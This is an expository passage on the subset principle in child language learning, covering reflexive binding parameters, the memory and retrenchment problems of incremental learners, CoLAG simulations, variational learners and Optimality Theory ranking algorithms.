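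Manzini and Wexler arrived at their five values by going from word to word and adding a value whenever the existing ones gave the wrong result, so the values' fit with those words is weak evidence for the scale. They also had to exempt reflexives in some positions from the rule, such as *caki* in the Korean sentence "John thinks that it made Mary sad that Bill hates *caki*". Here *caki* can mean Mary, although *Mary* isn't high enough in the sentence to be a normal antecedent.

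A Chinese example is a more serious problem. In "Zhangsan knew that Lisi disliked *ziji*", the reflexive can mean either man, so its value should be e. But Lust cites work by Jane Tang on sentences with three candidate antecedents. According to Tang, *ziji* in "Zhangsan thought that Lisi knew that Wangwu had no confidence in *ziji*" can mean Zhangsan or Wangwu, but not Lisi. No value on the scale excludes only the middle antecedent. A child limited to these five values would adopt e after hearing the shorter sentence, wrongly accept Lisi in the longer one, and never hear a sentence that corrects the error. As with the box drawn around the permitted speeds and loads, the learner follows the principle but still overgeneralizes because the hypothesis class does not contain the true rule.

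The objection with the most data behind it concerns Icelandic *sig*. Under value d, *sig* should behave the same way in subjunctive clauses as in infinitives, because neither has an indicative tense. Reuland (2017), in *Logophoric Anaphora in Icelandic*, shows that it doesn't:

| Sentence | Can *sig* have this meaning? | Prediction of value d |
|---|---|---|
| Mary was said to have made me wash *sig* (infinitive; *sig* = Mary) | yes | yes |
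| Peter was told that I loved *sig* (subjunctive; *sig* = Peter) | no | yes |
| John's opinion is that *sig* lacks talents (subjunctive; *sig* = John) | yes | no |

In infinitives, the reference of *sig* depends on the position of its antecedent. In subjunctive clauses, *sig* refers to the person whose thoughts or point of view the sentence reports, a use linguists call *logophoric*. Peter only receives somebody else's report, while the opinion in the last sentence is John's own, even though *John* is only part of the subject. In a passage of somebody's private thoughts, the *sig* in "she would certainly tell *sig* to leave" can refer to the thinker even if the passage contains no antecedent. A child who settled on value d would therefore both overgeneralize and undergeneralize.

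Tanya Reinhart and Eric Reuland developed a rival binding theory based on verbs. If the same individual fills two roles of a verb, as when John both does the washing and gets washed, the verb must be marked as reflexive. The marking can be part of the verb's own meaning or come from a complex word such as *himself*. A simple form like *sig*, which shows neither number nor gender, can't provide it. The theory treats logophoric uses separately. On this account, how far away an antecedent can be depends largely on the kind of word, and there is no five-step scale for the subset principle to order.

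MacLaughlin preferred this theory to Manzini and Wexler's, and some evidence from children supports it. In *Reflexivization and Logophoricity*, Sigurjonsdottir and Hyams (1992) tested 55 Icelandic children between the ages of three and six on 72 sentences. The children's use of *sig* with distant antecedents developed differently in subjunctives and infinitives. They also distinguished early between verbs like "shave", which let *sig* refer to the nearest subject or a more distant one, and verbs like "give", which strongly favor the distant one. The governing category parameter does not allow for differences between verbs.

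### Starting points that children seem to miss

Berwick suggested that a child who meets an unfamiliar word that could be a reflexive or a pronoun should first take it for a reflexive, since pronouns can occur in more places. Berwick admitted that the subset principle doesn't require this, because reflexives and pronouns mostly occur in different places, so neither set of places contains the other. In the studies Lust reviewed, children showed no general preference for reflexives. Whether they treated a reflexive like a pronoun or a pronoun like a reflexive depended on the context.

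A second prediction has better logical support. Obligatory rules give smaller languages than optional ones, so children should start by treating a connection between two phrases as obligatory. For English-speaking adults, the person running in *John saw Tom when running down the street* has to be John. Lust, Solan and colleagues found that young children instead used the situation to work out who was running. When they repeated the sentence, they often changed it to *when he was running*, with a pronoun that could refer to either man. These children accepted meanings that adults reject, and they must eventually have stopped doing so.

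Lust's remedy was to compare how restrictive the grammars are instead of comparing the languages they generate, which can reverse the principle's prediction. Icelandic forbids *They expect me to help them* when *they* and *them* refer to the same people, so it permits fewer sentences with pronouns than English, and the ordinary principle favors starting with the Icelandic setting. The linguist Wayne Harbert argued that English has the more restrictive grammar, which under Lust's version would favor starting with the English setting. But Lust's version removes the reason for having the principle, because the more restrictive grammar may generate the larger language.

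### Nesting without nested parameters

Even if the Subset Condition is false, one language can be a subset of another. For example, two grammars may have the same parameter settings and differ only in whether they allow *donate the museum a painting*.

Nesting can also come from a combination of parameters. Suppose there are two parameters, each with the values 0 and 1, and five possible sentences, A to E.

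| First parameter | Second parameter | Sentences generated |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | A, B, C |
| 1 | 0 | C, D |
| 0 | 1 | B, E |
| 1 | 1 | A |

Changing one parameter never produces a subset or a superset. Yet the last language is a subset of the first, so a child who has heard only A must choose the last. The subset principle still applies, because it compares whole languages. But the child can't rely on Manzini and Wexler's simple method of ranking the values of one parameter at a time, because it would never reveal that the first language is too large.

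### From adult languages to children's guesses

Comparing adult languages can show which mistakes positive examples would correct, if linguists have described the alternatives properly. It can also refute a proposed scale, as the Icelandic data do. But it can't show what a child guessed while learning the language. An adult who uses *himself* correctly may have started with value a, started with a larger governing category and narrowed it through indirect negative evidence, or worked out the limits from the form of the word.

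Children may be able to consider grammars that no known language uses, and adding one of these to the hypothesis class can change which hypothesis is minimal. Harbert also took the rarity of the Icelandic pattern across languages as a sign that it is not the natural starting point, but a pattern can be rare for historical reasons unrelated to how children learn.

More recent work has the same limitation. In *Syntactic diversity and language learnability*, Crisma, Guardiano and Longobardi present a list of questions that can be used to set 94 two-valued parameters in 69 languages from positive evidence alone. They reduce the work by setting only the parameters that have a positive value and by using the many implications between parameters. This is good evidence that the sentences of these languages contain enough information for someone who knows which questions to ask. Only studies of learners,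 including adults learning a second language, can show whether children ask similar questions.

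## What it would cost a child to obey the rule

Linguists adopted the subset principle because a child who guesses too large a language may never discover the mistake, but they said much less about what a child would need to obey it. In 2005 the linguist Janet Dean Fodor and the computer scientist William Sakas took up this question for syntax, following a paper by Mark Hale and Charles Reiss on the principle in phonology. To obey the principle, a child has to know which languages are subsets of which others and remember something about earlier sentences. The need for memory surprised Fodor and Sakas because psycholinguists widely assume that children learn *incrementally*, adjusting their grammar to each sentence and then forgetting the sentence.

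### How a child could tell which language is smaller

To compare two grammars, a child could produce sentences with one and check whether the other allows them. If the other grammar rejects a sentence, the first language isn't a subset of the second. But even if a thousand sentences pass, the next one might fail, so the test never confirms that one language contains the other, which is what the child has to know. The computer scientist Aravind Joshi noted that no program can decide this for every pair of context-free grammars.

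This obstacle applies to a child who has to work out the answer. If there are only finitely many possible human grammars, there is a correct table of which languages contain which others, and children might be born with it. With thirty parameters of two values each, the table would have to cover more than a billion grammars and more than 500 quadrillion pairs. Under Manzini and Wexler's Independence Principle, the child would need to know only which value of each parameter is narrower, a total of thirty facts.

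Fodor and Sakas's group at the City University of New York built CoLAG, a set of 3,072 simplified artificial languages that differ in 13 parameters. Fodor (2021) reports in *Language learnability* that more than 42 percent of the subset relations between these languages can't be predicted from the narrower and wider values of any single parameter.

Two parameters about topics show how this happens. A topic is a phrase at the front of a sentence that identifies what the sentence is about, like *beans* in *Beans, I like*. One parameter determines whether a sentence can lack a topic, and the other determines whether it can have a silent topic, which is present in the structure but not pronounced. For each parameter, "no" is the narrower value, and no language in the set has "yes" for both. If a child hears a sentence that begins with its verb, a "yes" for either parameter would explain why no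 topic is audible. The language with silent topics is the larger one, because it lets speakers leave out phrases that are otherwise obligatory. But a child who knows only that "no" is narrower for each parameter can't tell which language is larger, since each has one "yes" and one "no".

Fodor argues that an innate table doesn't need luck for every known parameter to start at its narrower value. If a parameter started at its wider value, no child would ever have a reason to leave it. Every language would end up with that value, and linguists would never notice the parameter. The parameters they do notice are therefore the ones that start at the narrower value.

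This answer is good for single parameters but weaker for choices between parameters, because different children might choose differently. Fodor warns that speakers in one community could then have permanently different grammars, and she answers "Unclear!" to the question of how a learner could cope.

### Why simpler grammars don't help

A child could avoid comparing languages if she could tell from a grammar's form how large its language was. In 1965 Chomsky proposed that children have an innate *evaluation measure*, which ranks the grammars that fit what they have heard. The early versions ranked the grammar with the fewest symbols highest.

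A preference for short grammars usually leads a child to too broad a rule, in syntax as with the French deletion rule. Some English speakers accept *Have you a dime?* but not *Want you a dime?*. A rule that lets any verb move in front of the subject is shorter than one that names the verbs that can, so a child with this preference will choose the rule that allows both questions.

Preferring long grammars is no better, because a grammar can get longer by gaining a condition that excludes sentences, a rule that generates more of them, or a rule that has no effect. If grammars are described by parameters, they all have the same length, since each is a list of the same number of values. The child could instead count the parameters set to their wider value, but the two topic grammars would tie.

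Katzir (2014), in *A cognitively plausible model for grammar induction*, points out that the problem Braine, Baker and Dell described defeats only learners who use Chomsky's measure, whereas Gold's theorem applies to every possible learner. Another measure, perhaps one that includes simplicity, might still work.

### Two parameters and a wrong turn

Even a child who knows which languages contain which can end up with a superset of the target language, as shown by an example that Fodor and Sakas took from the linguist Robin Clark. Two parameters, each with the value 0 or 1, give four grammars: 00, 10, 01 and 11. In this version of the example, letters stand for sentences.

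| Grammar | Sentences generated |
|---|---|
| 00 | A |
| 10 | A, B, C |
| 01 | A, B, D |
| 11 | A, B, C, D |

The target is 01, and the child starts with 00.

1. The child hears A, which fits 00, and changes nothing.
2. The child hears B. Both 10 and 01 allow it, and neither contains the other, so the subset principle permits either choice. The child picks 10.
3. The child hears D, which 10 doesn't allow. Setting the second parameter to 1 solves the problem, and the child now has 11.

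The child now has no way to discover that C is ungrammatical, because every sentence of the target belongs to 11. Yet the guess at step 2 was legitimate, and at step 3 the child changed only what the new sentence seemed to require.

To avoid the trap, the child must set the second parameter to 1 and return the first to 0 at the same time. Fodor and Sakas call this *retrenchment*, which means giving up part of the current hypothesis while changing it to fit a new example. The child has no direct evidence against C, but the only reason for accepting C was the guess about B, and 01 explains B just as well.

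Some well-known models of learning can't retrench in this way. In the Triggering Learning Algorithm, which Edward Gibson and Kenneth Wexler published in 1994, a learner who meets a sentence that the current grammar doesn't allow changes one parameter, and keeps the change if the new grammar allows the sentence. From 10, a single change leads to 00, which doesn't allow D, or to 11, which does. The learner can't reach 01 without changing two parameters at once.

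### A learner that remembers only one sentence

Retrenchment raises the question of how much to give up. Fodor and Sakas answered it by defining the principle in terms of the data that the learner still has. When a sentence doesn't fit the current grammar, the learner must move to a smallest language that contains the available data, that is, a minimal hypothesis for those data. If *s*₁, …, *s*ₜ are the sentences so far, the requirement is:

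- for a learner that remembers everything: choose a minimal hypothesis for {*s*₁, …, *s*ₜ}
- for an incremental learner: choose a minimal hypothesis for {*s*ₜ}

An incremental learner has only the current sentence to go on, so it must give up everything that sentence doesn't support. Suppose a child who already understands passives such as *the cup was broken* hears a sentence with a topic at the front for the first time. The child's grammar doesn't allow the sentence, so the child needs a new grammar. If a possible language has topics at the front but no passives, the child must choose it over a language with both. The next passive the child hears will bring passives back, but the child may then lose topics at the front.

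In Clark's example, this works well if the target is 01. When the learner hears D, it switches from 10 to 01, the smallest language that contains D, and never has to switch again. But if the target is 11, the learner switches to 10 when it hears C, to 01 when it hears D, and back to 10 at the next C. It never adopts 11, because no single sentence requires a language that large.

| What the learner does when a sentence doesn't fit | Target 01 | Target 11 |
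|---|---|---|
| keeps all the 1s it has set | may get stuck in 11 | reaches 11 |
| fits only the current sentence | reaches 01 | never settles |
| fits all the sentences so far | reaches 01 | reaches 11 |

The subset principle conflicts with incremental learning. A learner can overgeneralize permanently if it keeps its old grammar, but it can fail to learn the language if it discards that grammar.

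Grammar 10 is not an adequate record of the old sentences, because it contains C, which came from an arbitrary choice between two minimal hypotheses. A learner who treats C as established will end up in grammar 11. The intervals on the dial didn't have this problem, because the narrowest interval adds nothing that the examples don't already imply.

The conflict also disappears when the languages form a single chain, each inside the next, as under Manzini and Wexler's governing category parameter. The smallest language that contains a new sentence then also contains the current language, so the learner can move to it without losing any sentences. The conflict arises when two languages overlap and neither contains the other. A few parameters can together produce such overlaps even if each one nests its languages, as in Clark's example, where changing either parameter from 0 to 1 always gives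 a larger language.

### The sentences an incremental learner needs

An incremental learner that obeys the principle can adopt a language only when it hears a sentence that belongs to that language but to no smaller language inside it. Fodor and Sakas call such a sentence a *subset-free trigger*. It serves by itself as one of Angluin's telltales. In Clark's example, A is a subset-free trigger for 00, B and C are triggers for 10, and B and D are triggers for 01. The language of 11 has none, because each of its sentences also belongs to a smaller language inside it.

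If 11 also generated a sentence E that no other grammar allowed, the learner could adopt 11 on hearing E and would then keep it. A trigger makes its language reachable but doesn't guarantee that the learner will choose it, because the same sentence can be a trigger for more than one language, as B is for both 10 and 01.

It would be surprising if every human language had a subset-free trigger. Suppose that topics, passives and questions each depend on a separate parameter, and that a language has all three. If smaller languages exist with any two of them, the trigger has to contain all three at once. With twenty such parameters, one sentence would have to contain twenty constructions, and adults don't say sentences like that to toddlers. Some constructions may not be able to occur in the same sentence.

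### Exceptions that crowd out the rule

Speakers who accept *Have you a dime?* treat *have* differently from *want* and *lose*. Linguists describing these speakers need grammars in which a pattern can apply to a single verb, and idioms require patterns that apply to a single phrase. But if children can consider such grammars, they can explain any sentence they hear with a similarly narrow pattern.

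English allows a preposition such as *with* to appear without its object after it, as in *Who are you talking with now?*, but French doesn't. A child who hears this question could adopt the general English rule or record an exception for *talk with*. The exception gives a smaller language, so the subset principle requires the child to choose it. After hearing *Who are you playing with?*, the child must add a second exception. However long the list of exceptions becomes, it always allows less than the rule, so the child never learns the rule. No sentence could be a subset-free trigger for the rule, because a smaller language always contains that sentence as an exception.

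Perfect memory doesn't help the child, because the narrowest hypothesis that fits a thousand remembered sentences treats each one as an exception. The French child who memorizes words has the same problem.

A child who recorded an exception only when no general rule explained the sentence could still adopt too broad a rule, because general rules are easy to find. In German, any verb can move in front of the subject to form a question, so such a rule is available to every child. A child learning English who hears *Have you a dime?* would adopt it and wrongly accept *Want you a dime?*. Fodor lists this ambiguity, in which a sentence could be evidence for either a general rule or an isolated construction, as one of four kinds that a theory of learning has to deal with.

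### Ways of remembering more

The most direct repair is to store sentences. The child needn't store all of them. It is enough to keep those that forced a change of grammar, and to move each time to a minimal hypothesis for everything in the store. If the target is 11, the child stores C, then stores D, and adopts 11 as the only language that contains both.

When there are finitely many grammars, this always succeeds. The child can never return to a grammar that failed on a stored sentence, so the changes must stop. At that point the child's language contains every sentence of the target. It can't be larger than the target, because it is a minimal hypothesis for the stored sentences. But the child must remember the form of old sentences, possibly for years, and must search for a grammar that fits all of them whenever the current grammar fails on a new one.

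The child could instead remember which grammars have failed and choose, from the rest, one that generates a minimal language containing the current sentence. If the target is 11, C eliminates 00 and leads to 10, D eliminates 10 and leads to 01, and another C eliminates 01 and leaves only 11. The child doesn't need to remember any sentences, but the list of failed grammars may grow very long. With thirty parameters, a child who eliminated one grammar every second could take 34 years to get through them all.

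An *enumeration* reduces the memory to a single number, the child's place in a list. The child is born with this list of all the grammars, arranged so that every language comes after all of its proper subsets. When a sentence doesn't fit the current grammar, the child goes forward to the next one that allows it and never goes back. Every earlier grammar has failed on some sentence, so the child's place in the list records all the failures. The current language can't be a proper superset of the target, because then the target would have come earlier and the child would never have left it.

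An enumeration takes little memory, but it may be slow, since the child may have to go through a vast number of grammars. The order also has to be innate, which brings back the question of how children could know which languages contain which. And the procedure uses very little of the information in a sentence. A question that ends in *with* is good evidence about prepositions, but the child can use it only to accept or reject the next grammar in the order, which may also differ from the last one in other ways.

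Better memory also makes mistakes more harmful. Suppose the target is 01 and the child has reached it, and that a child who stores sentences has stored B and D. Then somebody says C by mistake. An incremental learner moves to 10, and the next D moves it back to 01. A learner that stores sentences now has both C and D and must adopt 11. A learner that eliminates grammars can never return to 01, and neither can one that follows the list 00, 10, 01, 11. The last three learners all end up in 11, where nothing will correct them. Children hear slips of the tongue and misunderstand sentences, so a realistic version of any of these repairs would need some way to forget.

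Fodor and Sakas concluded that every way they could find to reconcile the principle with incremental learning seemed to require a great deal of computation or memory, or to make learning very slow. It remains open whether children learn in one of these ways or do something else.

### Waiting for clear evidence

The child in Clark's example went wrong by acting on B, an ambiguous sentence. A child who ignored B could wait for D, which only grammars with a 1 for the second parameter allow, and set that parameter permanently. If the target is 11, C will set the first parameter as well. The child doesn't have to remember either sentence or give anything up, because a value set by an unambiguous sentence is as reliable as the sentence itself.

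This works only if languages have enough unambiguous sentences. Sakas and Fodor's *Disambiguating Syntactic Triggers* presents evidence from a set of artificial languages that they may. Many sentences are ambiguous between parameter values, but unambiguous ones can exist alongside them, and Sakas and Fodor consider it feasible after all for a child to set parameters once and for all.

Wexler objects that unambiguous triggers are lacking, and that children would need a huge number of complex built-in descriptions to recognize the right sentences. He also cites a system of innate cues that Elan Dresher and Jonathan Kaye designed for learning word stress. He says it failed even though stress has only a small, finite set of patterns.

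Even where the right sentences exist, the child has to notice that they are unambiguous. To be certain, the child would need to work out every possible analysis of a sentence, which Fodor says even adults can't do. An easier rule is to stop learning from a sentence as soon as two analyses seem possible. But in *Sue doesn't know Bill is a librarian*, two analyses are possible at *Bill*, and the next word rules one out. A child who gave up at *Bill* would miss the chance to learn from this sentence and many others like it.

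### Doing without the rule

Perhaps children don't apply the subset principle and choose narrow languages for some other reason. In her 2021 account, Fodor suggests the reason may lie in how people understand sentences. Parameter values are small pieces of sentence structure, which she calls *treelets*. The child tries to understand a sentence with the current grammar. If a word doesn't fit anywhere, the child looks among the innate treelets for one that can connect the word to the rest of the sentence, and adopts that treelet or makes it easier to use next time.

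For example, a child learning French hears *Pierre compte souvent ses poulets* ("Pierre often counts his chickens") and expects the object right after the verb, but hears the adverb *souvent* there instead. The child therefore needs a treelet that lets the verb move ahead of the adverb. A child learning English hears *Peter often counts his chickens* and needs a different treelet. Each child can adopt the treelet the sentence requires without trying out whole grammars.

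When two treelets would do, the child uses the one that gives the analysis people generally find easier, and this can turn out to be the safe choice. In a language like German, where the object can go first, *Puppies love children* could mean that children love puppies. An English-speaking child who analyzed it this way might then say *Cookies love children* to mean that children love cookies. Children rarely if ever make this mistake, and Fodor suggests that this is because of a general preference for keeping phrases in their usual positions. In the case of the missing topic, similar preferences favor a sentence with no topic over one with a silent topic, and so favor the smaller language.

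If this were always so, children would obey the principle without knowing anything about subsets, but the same preferences can mislead them. In *While Mary was mending the sock fell off her lap*, most people first take *the sock* as the thing Mary was mending, which leaves *fell* without a subject. An adult goes back and tries again, but a child might keep the first analysis and decide that the language allows missing subjects.

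Fodor concedes that children don't hear sentences this elaborate, but they can misinterpret simpler ones too. In an experiment by John Trueswell and colleagues, some five-year-olds responded to *Put the frog on the napkin in the box* by putting the frog on the napkin and then into the box. They seem to have taken the sentence as two instructions with no *and* between them, a construction that some other languages allow.

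Fodor tentatively suggests that treelets gain strength gradually. A wrong treelet that helps the child parse only an occasional sentence stays weak, while the right one gets regular use. Fodor notes that this still needs testing. Gradual strengthening should help with rare misunderstandings, but if people's preferences consistently favor the treelet for the larger language, repetition will strengthen the error.

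Another possibility is that children learn from what they don't hear. Katzir describes James Horning's 1969 proof that positive examples can be enough to learn languages that are unlearnable in Gold's sense. The proof assumes that sentences are independent random samples from a context-free grammar with probabilities attached to its rules, and it relies on a suitably changed standard of success. Chater and Vitanyi (2006) likewise reject the conclusion that a child needs negative examples to recover from overgeneralizing. Their ideal learner looks for the shortest encoding of everything it has heard, much like the minimum description length learner of Rasin and colleagues.

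Fodor and Sakas considered this approach psychologically unrealistic. It also does little to reduce the need for memory, because the learner can prefer a rule to a long list of exceptions only by comparing how compactly each encodes the whole collection of examples.

### What the conflict depends on

The conflict arises when the learner gets only positive examples, acts on ambiguous ones, remembers neither old sentences nor failed grammars, and strictly obeys the principle whenever it changes its grammar. The target must also be one like 11, which has no subset-free trigger. Each of the repairs has to give up at least one of these assumptions. The conflict doesn't depend on infinite languages, noisy speech or limited computing power, since Clark's example has only four languages with at most four sentences each, and the child hears no errors and knows every subset relation.

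The conflict is milder when the learner keeps its grammar until a sentence contradicts it. A learner that applied the principle afresh to every sentence would retreat to 00 each time it heard A, and would forget even constructions it had just used successfully.

A system that can store all its data would reach 11 after hearing C and D. It still has to work out which hypotheses contain which others, and if its hypothesis class allows a separate exception for every example, it will never generalize. After A and B it also has to choose between 10 and 01, and if it picks 10 when the target is 01, it will wrongly accept C until it hears D.

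## Computer simulations of cautious learners

We know from the arguments about memory and computation that obeying the subset principle makes learning harder, but not how much harder or which repair adds the least difficulty. Hoskey (2008), in *Psychocomputational Models of Subset Principle Compliance in Simulated Language Learning*, measured this by turning several of the repairs into computer programs. Each program made 100 attempts to learn each of the 3,072 CoLAG languages. In each attempt, it received randomly chosen sentences, all equally likely, and failed if it had not reached the target language after 10,000 of them.

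Most of the programs are given information in advance about which languages contain which others, and they rule out any grammar that fails on a sentence. They may adopt only a *smallest* remaining grammar, meaning one whose language contains no other remaining grammar's language. Hoskey limited most of them to two grammars per sentence to keep the work realistic for a child. A *parse* in the table is one attempt to analyze a sentence with a grammar, and the averages cover successful attempts only.

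| How the learner replaces a failed grammar | Success | Sentences | Parses |
|---|---|---|---|
| picks any smallest remaining grammar at random | 100% | 859 | 1,589 |
| analyzes the sentence in a random way, and adopts the grammar this gives only if it is a smallest one | 42% | 2,483 | 2,483 |
| does the same, but prefers default parameter values | 26% | 454 | 454 |
| analyzes the sentence using only smallest remaining grammars | 100% | 140 | 140 |
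| crosses nothing off, and moves to a smallest language containing the current sentence | 95% | 188 | 586 |

The learners in the second and third rows do badly because they look for an analysis first and check the subset principle afterwards. If the check fails, they keep the old grammar and learn nothing from the sentence. Preferring default values was supposed to help, since defaults are the narrower values of individual parameters. But sometimes the larger of two languages has more defaults than the smaller one. The learner then always considers the larger language first, can't adopt it until it has ruled out the smaller one, and never tries the smaller one. As a result, it can't learn the smaller language or any language that contains it, including the larger one.

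The last row shows how often an incremental learner runs into the difficulty that Fodor and Sakas described. Each sentence of one language also belongs to at least one smaller language inside it, and the learner failed on that language all 100 times. Another language has 279 sentences, and only one of them belongs to no smaller language inside it. The learner would hear that sentence about 36 times in 10,000 sentences, yet it succeeded in only 35 percent of its attempts. Presumably the sentence also belongs to languages that are not contained in the target language, and the learner often chose one of those.

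Hoskey also tested learners that go through a fixed list in which every language comes after its subsets, and concluded that they do worse than learners that use the subset relations directly. The figures support this only in part. A learner that went through the list without storing sentences needed 1,549 parses on average, about half the number of languages and slightly fewer than the learner in the first row. The large reduction in parses came with the learner in the fourth row, which uses the sentence itself to find a suitable grammar. Hoskey acknowledges that this learner is given information that is hard to work out, namely which combinations of parameter values give a smallest language.

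### A preference instead of a prohibition

All of Hoskey's learners obey the subset principle, so the results contain no rate of overgeneralization for learners without it. The nearest thing to a comparison comes from the *variational learner*, a statistical model by the linguist Charles Yang. It has a weight *w* between 0 and 1 for each parameter, which is the probability that it will try the value 1. For each sentence it picks a grammar at random according to its weights. If the grammar can analyze the sentence, the learner makes the values it used a little more likely:

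- after a success with value 1, *w* rises by *R*(1 − *w*)
- after a success with value 0, *w* falls by *Rw*

where *R* is the learning rate. Dey and Sakas (2025), in *Performance and competence intertwined*, point out that this learner can settle on a superset of the target. One can see why by taking value 1 to mean that subjects are optional, and supposing that the target requires them and that the learner has all the other parameters right. Both values then succeed on every sentence. The average change in *w* is *w* × *R*(1 − *w*) − (1 − *w*) × *Rw*, which is zero. A weight that starts at one half therefore wanders, and is as likely to end at the wrong value as at the right one.

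As a remedy, Yang suggested that whenever the value for the larger language succeeds, the learner should check whether the value for the smaller one would have succeeded too, and if so reward that value instead. Dey and Sakas tried this on a version of English with optional subjects, where the larger language is the correct one. All 100 simulated children wrongly concluded that subjects were obligatory. When Dey and Sakas gave the learner a higher rate for sentences that only the larger language allows (0.008, against 0.001 for the others), all 100 succeeded.

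Suppose that a fraction *q* of the sentences appear to require the larger language. With a high rate *R* for these and a low rate *r* for the rest, the average change in the weight is

*w* × [*qR*(1 − *w*) − (1 − *q*)*r*].

If the rates *R* and *r* are equal, a weight of one half will fall unless more than two thirds of the sentences lack a subject. If *R* is eight times *r*, the weight will rise even if only one fifth of the sentences lack a subject.

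The higher rate also makes the learner more sensitive to errors. In another simulation, the target was English, which requires subjects, but the simulated children sometimes took a command like *Play with blocks* for a statement without a subject. *R* was 40 times *r*. The weight for optional subjects rose from 0.5 to about 0.8, then fell as the misunderstandings became less common. According to the formula, with these rates the weight can't fall to zero until fewer than one sentence in 41 is misleading.

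This learner starts undecided and may overgeneralize for a long time, so it doesn't obey the subset principle. It still needs information about which parameter value gives the larger language. Dey and Sakas tested it on a single parameter. Its check changes one parameter at a time, so it could miss the many subset relations in CoLAG that depend on several parameters together.

### Learning which words are possible

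English speakers can tell that *blick* could be an English word and *bnick* could not, although they have heard neither. Children have to learn these limits from existing words. Jarosz (2009) describes this as the subset problem applied to words instead of sentences.

Most simulations of this problem use *Optimality Theory*, which Alan Prince and Paul Smolensky introduced in 1993. In this theory, a speaker has a stored form of each word, and the grammar determines its pronunciation. The grammar is a ranked list of two kinds of constraint. *Output constraints* (linguists call them markedness constraints) forbid certain sounds or sequences. *Faithfulness constraints* require the pronunciation to match the stored form. When two pronunciations compete, the winner is the one that better satisfies the highest-ranked constraint that distinguishes them.

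If faithfulness comes first, speakers pronounce any stored form as it is, so every word is possible. Putting the output constraints first allows only a few kinds of words, because the grammar then changes most stored forms. Learners in these simulations therefore start with the output constraints on top and move them down only when a word they hear requires it.

A good starting point isn't enough, because there may be several ways to move constraints down. The following example is a reduced version of the simplified Korean used by Hayes, in *Phonological acquisition in Optimality Theory* (2004). The learner hears *ta*, *tʰa*, *ada* and *atʰa*, where *tʰ* is a *t* with a puff of air, called aspiration. It never hears *da* or *ata*. It assumes that the stored forms are the same as what it hears, and has six constraints:

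- output: no *dʰ*; no voiceless consonant (such as *t*) between vowels; no voiced stop (such as *d*); no aspiration
- faithfulness: keep aspiration; keep voicing

The learner builds its ranking from the top.

1. "No *dʰ*" would never change a word the learner has heard, so it goes first. Each of the other output constraints would change one. For example, "no aspiration" would turn *tʰa* into *ta*.
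2. The learner now needs a faithfulness constraint. It chooses "keep aspiration", which protects *tʰa* and *atʰa*. "No aspiration" and "no voiceless consonant between vowels" can safely come next.
3. The second of these prevents *ada* from becoming *ata*, so "no voiced stop" can follow.
4. "Keep voicing" goes last.

This grammar would turn a stored *da* into *ta* and a stored *ata* into *ada*, so it correctly excludes both *da* and *ata*. If the learner had chosen "keep voicing" at step 2, it would still have needed "keep aspiration" later to keep *tʰa* unchanged. That grammar would also allow everything the learner had heard, but it would accept *da* and *ata* too.

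Prince and Bruce Tesar's 2004 algorithm, Biased Constraint Demotion, avoids the mistake by choosing the faithfulness constraint that allows the most output constraints to come next. In the example, "keep aspiration" allows three to follow before the learner needs another faithfulness constraint, and "keep voicing" allows only two. Hayes's algorithm, Low Faithfulness Constraint Demotion, chooses the faithfulness constraint with the least support from other constraints. Only "keep aspiration" prevents *tʰa* from becoming *ta*, whereas an output constraint can keep *ada* unchanged.

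Both algorithms treat low-ranked faithfulness as a sign that a grammar is restrictive, rather than comparing sets of words, and this sign can be wrong. In the full version of the simplified Korean, words can end in *t* but not in *tʰ*. A learner could explain the aspiration it hears with "keep aspiration" or with "keep aspiration before a vowel", but the first would wrongly allow *tatʰ*. Hayes reports that Prince and Tesar's algorithm learned this language incorrectly, but succeeded once it also preferred specific faithfulness constraints to general ones. Tessier includes this preference in a longer order of biases, which applies at the start and each time the learner has to choose a ranking.

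Hayes's own algorithm learned the language, but it failed on the same words when he added a "crazy" constraint requiring stops to be aspirated. This is probably because the new constraint also prevents *tʰa* from becoming *ta*, so "keep aspiration before a vowel" no longer stands out as the constraint with the least help.

These successes also depend on giving the learner the right stored forms. Jarosz cites a 2002 objection by John Alderete and Tesar that a bias in the ranking may not be enough if the learner also has to discover the stored forms. A learner that stores a word incorrectly may need a more permissive ranking to pronounce it.

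### Narrow sets need detailed descriptions

Mark Hale and Charles Reiss argued in 2003 that phonologists often apply the subset principle the wrong way round, by assuming that a child who begins with a small language begins with few sounds and few distinctions and adds more later. Cahill's (2011) review of *The Phonological Enterprise*, the 2008 book in which they developed the argument, gives their example of a child who can represent only the vowels *i*, *u* and *a*. If the child hears a fourth vowel close to *i*, they must either treat it as one of the three, probably *i*, or fail to represent it at all. Either way, the child cannot learn that it is a new vowel, because noticing the difference would require already having the features that distinguish it from *i*.

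Hale and Reiss illustrate this with grammars for a deck of cards, varying which card features the learner can represent. Suppose only hearts are permitted and the learner first sees the five of hearts.

| What the learner can represent | Narrowest description of the card | Cards accepted |
|---|---|---|
| color | a red card | 26 |
| color and suit | a heart | 13 |
| color, suit and number | the five of hearts | 1 |

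The learner who knows only colors accepts the diamonds and can never stop, because it can't tell them from hearts. The learner with all three features starts with a hypothesis that covers only one card, and drops the number when it sees the nine of hearts. Find-S learned the delivery rule in the same way. Hale and Reiss conclude that children must have all the features of human speech sounds available from birth.

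Hale and Reiss apply the same reasoning to rules. In Georgian, *l* has a plain form before *i* and *e* and a different form before *a*, *o* and *u*. The child would first learn separate, fully detailed rules for *i* and *e*, then combine them by dropping the feature that distinguishes the two vowels. The result is the most detailed rule that covers all the cases, whereas linguists usually look for the shortest one. Cahill objects that they appeal to economy elsewhere in the book but abandon it here.

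The argument is convincing against theories in which children gradually become able to represent distinctions. It is weaker against the ranking algorithms, whose learners can represent aspiration and voicing from the start and only have to discover which differences matter in their language. (Hale and Reiss also reject innate constraints, but for other reasons.) Having every feature also doesn't guarantee a correct generalization, since a learner that never drops a feature will only memorize its examples.

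### Statistical replacements

A learner can also reach a narrow grammar because a broad one makes the data less probable. In Clark's example, a child could get stuck in grammar 11 (A, B, C and D) when the target was 01 (A, B and D). If all the sentences of a language are equally likely, each sentence the child hears has probability 1/4 under 11 and 1/3 under 01. After 20 sentences without a C, the data are (4/3)²⁰, or about 315, times as probable under 01. A child who compares probabilities can therefore leave the larger language without being corrected. But if speakers of 11 used C only once in a hundred sentences, the same data would be only about 1.2 times as probable under 01.

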